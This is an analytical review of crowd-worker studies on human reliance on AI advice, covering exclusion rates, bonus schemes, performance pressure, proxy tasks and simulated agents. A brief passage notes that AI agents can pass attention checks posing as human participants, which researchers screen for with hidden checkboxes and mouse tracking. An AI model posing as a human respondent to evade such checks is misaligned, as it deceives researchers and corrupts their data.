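Some researchers now screen participants heavily. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked Prolific participants to act as managers and assign tasks to a person or an AI. They tracked mouse movements, recorded when participants left the study window and included a hidden checkbox to catch AI agents. In the larger of two experiments, 275 of 905 people failed these checks or a comprehension quiz, as did 107 of 344 in the smaller one. The rules were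 strict to guard against bots, so the failures probably include real people who were distracted. Screening also cannot show whether the findings hold for real managerial choices, which Collins and colleagues say future work should examine.

Exclusion rates vary a great deal across the studies in this field.

| Study | Participants before exclusions | Excluded for quality or missing data | Share |
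|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 255 | 15 | 6% |
| Mehrotra and colleagues, lay sample | 209 | 29 | 14% |
| *Knowing About Knowing* | 314 | 65 | 21% |
| Collins and colleagues, larger experiment | 905 | 275 | 30% |
| He and colleagues, skin lesions | 486 | 206 | 42% |

These figures depend more on the exclusion rules than on the workers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* dropped only people who failed a comprehension check twice or did not finish. The skin lesion study dropped anyone who failed one of three attention checks or had a missing response. Strict rules give cleaner data, but the people who remain may be more careful than ordinary users of an AI system or doctors at the end of a long shift.

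### What the safeguards can fix

Gadiraju was researching unreliable crowd workers years before most of these studies. He and colleagues cite his 2015 research for the attention checks in the skin lesion study. He has also worked on selecting workers by their behavioural traces and by how well they assess their own performance. Attention checks, minimum approval ratings on the platform and behavioural traces all address inattention. Westwood's results suggest that attention checks are no longer very effective against a capable AI agent. Behavioural traces may work better, and Collins and colleagues apply the same idea in their mouse tracking.

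Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing exclusions or statistical tests after seeing the results. This matters when a team discards 30% or 40% of its sample, because a convenient exclusion rule could otherwise change the findings. Preregistration does not solve crowd workers' inattention or lack of expertise.

Gadiraju also co-wrote a 2021 checklist of cognitive biases that the design of a crowdsourcing task can introduce. He and colleagues applied it to the skin lesion study and reported possible overconfidence and confirmation bias. They added that self-interest may have kept crowd workers from checking the explanations thoroughly. The checklist helps researchers find and disclose such problems, but it can't correct data they have already collected.

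Selecting workers by self-assessment comes closest to addressing expertise, because it can pick out people who are good at a task and know their limits, but it can only find skills that crowd workers already have. In an earlier part of the analogy project, requiring effort did not make up for missing knowledge. The team asked 100 crowd workers to write analogies and blocked them from copying words from the task or repeating themselves, but about a third of the analogies were still factually wrong.

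Researchers can also measure participants' expertise and account for it in the analysis, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did with knowledge of cars. This works if the sample includes people who know a lot about the subject, but researchers can't use it to estimate how dermatologists would behave if the sample has none.

Recruiting professionals is the only direct answer to this criticism, but it is hard at the scale of these experiments. Gadiraju and colleagues calculated that they needed 265 people for their five groups, while Mehrotra and colleagues found 12 retired officers. A more realistic design would have each professional judge some cases with one interface and some with another. The researchers could then compare the same person's decisions and would need far fewer people. They could first use crowd workers to choose which two interfaces to test.

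## Low-stakes tasks and the step to real decisions

A crowd worker who gets a question wrong usually loses a few pence, whereas a loan officer who approves a bad loan may be held responsible for it, and a doctor who misses a melanoma may harm a patient. Recruiting professionals would not remove this difference in stakes, because a doctor who judges practice images for a study puts no patient at risk.

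Lee and See, whose work on trust in automation Gadiraju's group draws on, define trust as an attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". By this definition, an experiment in which nothing can go wrong for the participants does not measure trust. Reliance, however, is what people do with advice, and researchers can measure it whether or not anything is at stake. Critics of the group's reliance measures therefore have to show that low stakes change how people behave.

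### What a mistake costs a crowd worker

Gadiraju and his colleagues use bonuses to make participants vulnerable in Lee and See's sense. In the pilot for their 2023 experiment with logic problems, they paid £7.50 an hour for an estimated 33 minutes, or about £4.13, plus £0.05 for each correct decision. In the main study, they paid £2.50 for an estimated 20 minutes, which is the same hourly rate, plus £0.10 for each correct decision on 16 questions. Participants took about 32 minutes on average, so base pay was about £4.70 an hour. At that pace, someone with nine correct answers would have earned about £6.40 an hour including bonuses.

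These sums give people little reason to use the AI well. Copying the AI every time would have raised their average accuracy by about 10 percentage points and earned them about 12p more over the 12 main questions.

Careful thought paid even less. At £7.50 an hour, a minute of a worker's time is worth 12.5p. If an extra minute on a problem raises the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points, it adds 2.5p to the expected bonus. A worker who cared only about money would hurry on to the next study. Participants took much longer than estimated, which suggests that many had other motives, such as interest in the puzzles or fear of having their work rejected, though these also differ from a loan officer's motives.

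### How researchers choose what to pay

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, published up to November 2023. Forty-seven described both a base payment and a bonus, and eight did not mention payment. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amounts they chose. In 36 papers they stated a purpose for the incentives, mostly to make the experiment more realistic, but only 12 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Many researchers thus relied on payment to simulate real stakes without checking whether it worked.

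Kaur and her co-authors propose a procedure with five steps, the Incentive-Tuning Framework:

1. Decide what the payment is for, such as fair compensation, accurate answers or a sense of risk.
2. Set the base pay, using minimum wages, platform recommendations, earlier studies and pilots. Harder tasks may need higher pay.
3. Decide whether to offer a bonus and how large it should be. A bonus can reward performance, completion of an optional task or luck. If it rewards performance, choose what to measure and how the score translates into money.
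4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider whether the scheme worked and how it may have affected the results.

They also provide a reporting template and a public repository of payment schemes.

The third step is the hardest in a study of reliance. Kaur and colleagues work through an earlier trip-planning experiment that paid £8 an hour and £0.20 for each accurate response. They consider paying more for correct answers when the AI is wrong, to discourage blind copying. They reject this because the bonus would encourage appropriate reliance, which the researchers wanted to measure. They also decide against penalties because the task seemed low-risk.

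This is sensible advice for designing a study, and consistent reporting would make results easier to compare. But the advice doesn't show that a bonus can stand in for a real consequence. Kaur and her colleagues applied the framework to existing studies without rerunning them, and they leave open whether bonuses and penalties create higher stakes.

### Experiments that raise the stakes

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Nikita Haduong and Noah Smith tested this with 302 Prolific participants. Each participant judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice that was right half the time. The payment rules changed after every eight reviews, in random order:

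- Under the baseline rule, a correct answer earned $0.50.
- Under payment pressure, a correct answer earned $0.50 and a wrong one cost $0.80.
- Under time pressure, a correct answer earned $0.50 only if it came within 30 seconds.

About a third of the participants saw no explanations. Another third saw highlighted words, and the rest read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

When threatened with losing money, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Relative self-reliance fell by 6% among people without explanations and by 8% among those with ChatGPT's explanations, so if anything they resisted wrong advice less well. These shifts may be noise, because pressure did not significantly predict relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance in the researchers' statistical models.

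Time pressure reduced performance more. Participants took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, although they had time to spare, and their accuracy fell. Among those who saw explanations, relative AI reliance and self-reliance both fell too. Haduong and Smith suggest that people under time pressure relied more on the AI. That would explain lower self-reliance, but it should have raised relative AI reliance, since someone who relies more on the AI also accepts more of its good advice. A fall in both measures fits better with people getting worse at telling good advice from bad.

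The task gave participants little chance to respond well to payment pressure. To avoid losing money, they had to get about 62% of the reviews right. People in earlier research got about 55% right unaided, and copying the AI would have given 50%. The loss was also partly nominal, because the researchers guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour. Haduong and Smith call for further tests on tasks that people can do better than chance. A logic problem would be a good candidate, because careful reading can reveal the AI's mistake.

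Collins and colleagues varied only how the stakes were described. In the larger of their task-assignment experiments, 600 participants saw how accurate the person and the AI were expected to be on each of 63 projects, how much the person would enjoy the work, and a label marking the project as low, medium or high stakes. One point of accuracy counted for as much as 2.96 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, a manager would therefore give a low-stakes project to the person once the expected enjoyment reached about 30 points, but a high-stakes project only once it reached about 61.

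Labels can evidently change choices even when pay is flat. But each participant saw all three labels and could easily guess that "high stakes" was a cue to care more about accuracy. They also chose who should do a job and had no advice to accept or reject, so the result provides little evidence about over-reliance.

Earlier findings also conflict. Kaur and her colleagues cite one experiment in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on laypeople's trust in a model, within the narrow range tested. Both may be right, since trust and over-reliance are different outcomes. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people over-relied less when a correct answer was worth more to them. Haduong and Smith cite a 2023 survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility lowered appropriate reliance.

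It is therefore unclear whether low stakes make crowd studies overstate or understate over-reliance. The answer probably depends largely on whether extra care helps. Higher stakes might well lead people to reread a logic problem and catch the AI's error, in which case the group's logic experiment overstates how often people follow bad advice. More care may not help people spot fake hotel reviews, a task at which they do little better than chance. Real stakes also tend to come with deadlines and responsibility, which can make decisions worse.

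Stakes may also change which interface looks best. This matters more for Gadiraju's group because its strongest evidence comes from comparing interfaces. ChatGPT's explanations improved both reliance measures under Haduong and Smith's baseline rule, but pressure cancelled the benefit. The highlighted words lowered relative AI reliance under the same rule, and payment pressure partly reversed this. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to assume that a ranking of interfaces found at 10p a question will hold in a hospital.

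### Simplified tasks and simulated systems

Even with the right stakes, a task can be too unlike the real decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave two groups of crowd workers the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged their fat content. One group predicted the AI's decisions, while the other judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. Both groups saw two kinds of explanation, one showing similar meals and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised.

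People who predicted the AI's decision preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals. People who made the decision themselves preferred and trusted explanations that listed ingredients, but they caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals. A designer who relied on the prediction task would therefore have misjudged what users like, and following the preferences from the decision task would have meant choosing the explanation that was worse for catching errors.

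Buçinca and colleagues use "proxy task" more narrowly than most critics of crowd studies, to mean tasks such as predicting the AI's output, which force people to pay attention to the AI. Gadiraju's group asks people to make the decision, so the criticism of proxy tasks does not apply directly to its experiments. The group also measures both what people do and what they say about their trust, as Buçinca and colleagues recommend. But a milder version of the problem remains, because the two-stage procedure also draws attention to the advice, which a busy loan officer might barely glance at.

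In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) review the tasks in recent studies and argue that the field largely overlooks the need to replicate realistic decisions. Studies often simulate the AI too, as did seven of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis examined.

Simulation lets researchers decide when the AI is wrong, and they need plenty of errors to measure participants' self-reliance. The AI's accuracy was between 67% and 71% in the group's experiments on logic problems, factual claims and skin lesions. With 95% accuracy and randomly placed errors, more than half of the participants would have seen no errors in 12 questions. But people who see an error about every third question have good reason to stay alert. Someone whose assistant has been right 50 times in a row may stop checking, and an experiment with frequent errors will not capture this.

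Results from early experiments may understate over-reliance on current AI systems. In many of those experiments, the AI offered a label or an answer, perhaps with highlighted text. Current assistants also write fluent reasons for their advice, including bad advice. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, ChatGPT would produce an explanation for either verdict on the same hotel review. Gadiraju's group has found greater over-reliance in loan decisions when a large language model ran the chat.

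Most experiments also last only one sitting. The logic study took about half an hour, while a bank might use the same system for years. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation from Eindhoven, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Early experiences could anchor people's later behaviour and leave them relying too much or too little for a while. Participants also became more tolerant of the AI's errors as they grew familiar with it. If this happens at work, single-session studies will tend to understate long-term over-reliance.

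### The group's more realistic experiments

Recent work by Gadiraju's group is closer to how people now use AI. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 participants worked with an AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as giving advice. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each step into an action, such as setting an alarm. The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they supervised its execution. Those who supervised could approve each action, give feedback or specify a different action.

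The six tasks included exchanging currency, repaying a credit card debt of $12,000 and planning a trip to Japan. These are closer to everyday use than multiple-choice questions, and participants could step in before the agent finished. A language model wrote the original plans, so the researchers did not invent the flaws, but they did choose the tasks so that three plans were correct and three were flawed.

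The agent worked in a simulated environment, so the credit card payment involved no real money and participants could lose nothing from it. The researchers asked nine people in a pilot how risky each of ten tasks seemed, labelled the top five high-risk, and chose three tasks from each half. All three high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones, so a difference between the two sets could come from the risk or from the quality of the plans. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations older than the GPT-6.1 Sol that Collins and colleagues tested in 2026. How often people need to correct such an agent, and which mistakes they need to catch, will have changed a great deal.

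In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) made the money matter more but used a less realistic task. Their 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops needed from the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, they received a useful rule to look mainly at the wind and ignore the temperature. For the hard crop, they had to work out the pattern themselves. After practice rounds that showed how accurate they and the AI were, they made ten predictions for each crop, choosing each time whether to use their own or delegate to the AI.

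The researchers drew one of the ten rounds at random to set the bonus. A perfect prediction earned £2.50, and each unit of error reduced the bonus by about 7p. Bonuses averaged £2.03 on top of a base payment of £1.50, so most of a typical participant's pay depended on these choices. In the logic experiment, nine correct answers would have earned a bonus of £0.90 on top of £2.50.

The experiment tested choice independence, the principle that a decision about one task should not depend on the AI's performance at an unrelated one. The table gives the share of predictions that participants delegated to the AI when it was as good as possible at the crop in question. Some participants used an AI that was equally good at the other crop, and others used one that made systematic errors with the other crop. The researchers also varied whether the random error, which nobody could predict, was small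 and frequent or large and rare.

| Crop | Random error | AI good at both crops | AI poor at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small and frequent | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large and rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small and frequent | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large and rare | 71% | 82% |

All the differences except the one in the third row were statistically significant. Participants delegated predictions for the easy crop less often when the AI was bad at the hard one, although its performance on the hard crop had no bearing on its predictions for the easy one. Under-reliance was also common even with more money at stake. When the AI was good at both crops and the random error was small, participants' own predictions for the easy crop were off by 7.8 units on average and the AI's by 2.5, but participants still made more than half of these predictions themselves.

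Erlei and colleagues defend the abstract task because it gave them control over what the AI predicted and what participants saw. This is a strong defence for the question they asked, since one clear case is enough to show that people can violate choice independence. In a hospital, an AI that is worse at one diagnosis will usually differ in other ways too, such as its training data or its reputation among staff. In an artificial setting with random assignment, researchers can change only the AI's performance on the second task and attribute the difference in delegation to it.

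Control is much less useful for predicting what will happen elsewhere. Erlei and his colleagues acknowledge that they left out almost all of the context of real decisions, that the degree of risk could matter a great deal, and that a short rule is a poor substitute for an expert's experience. They also concede that an AI with errors as large as theirs might never be deployed. Their own results show how much such details can matter. When the AI's random errors were large and rare, its failures at one crop made people delegate the other crop less if it was easy and more if it was hard. If a bank learned that its credit model was bad at detecting fraud, it could not tell from these results whether its loan officers would start to ignore the model's good advice on loans or follow it more often.
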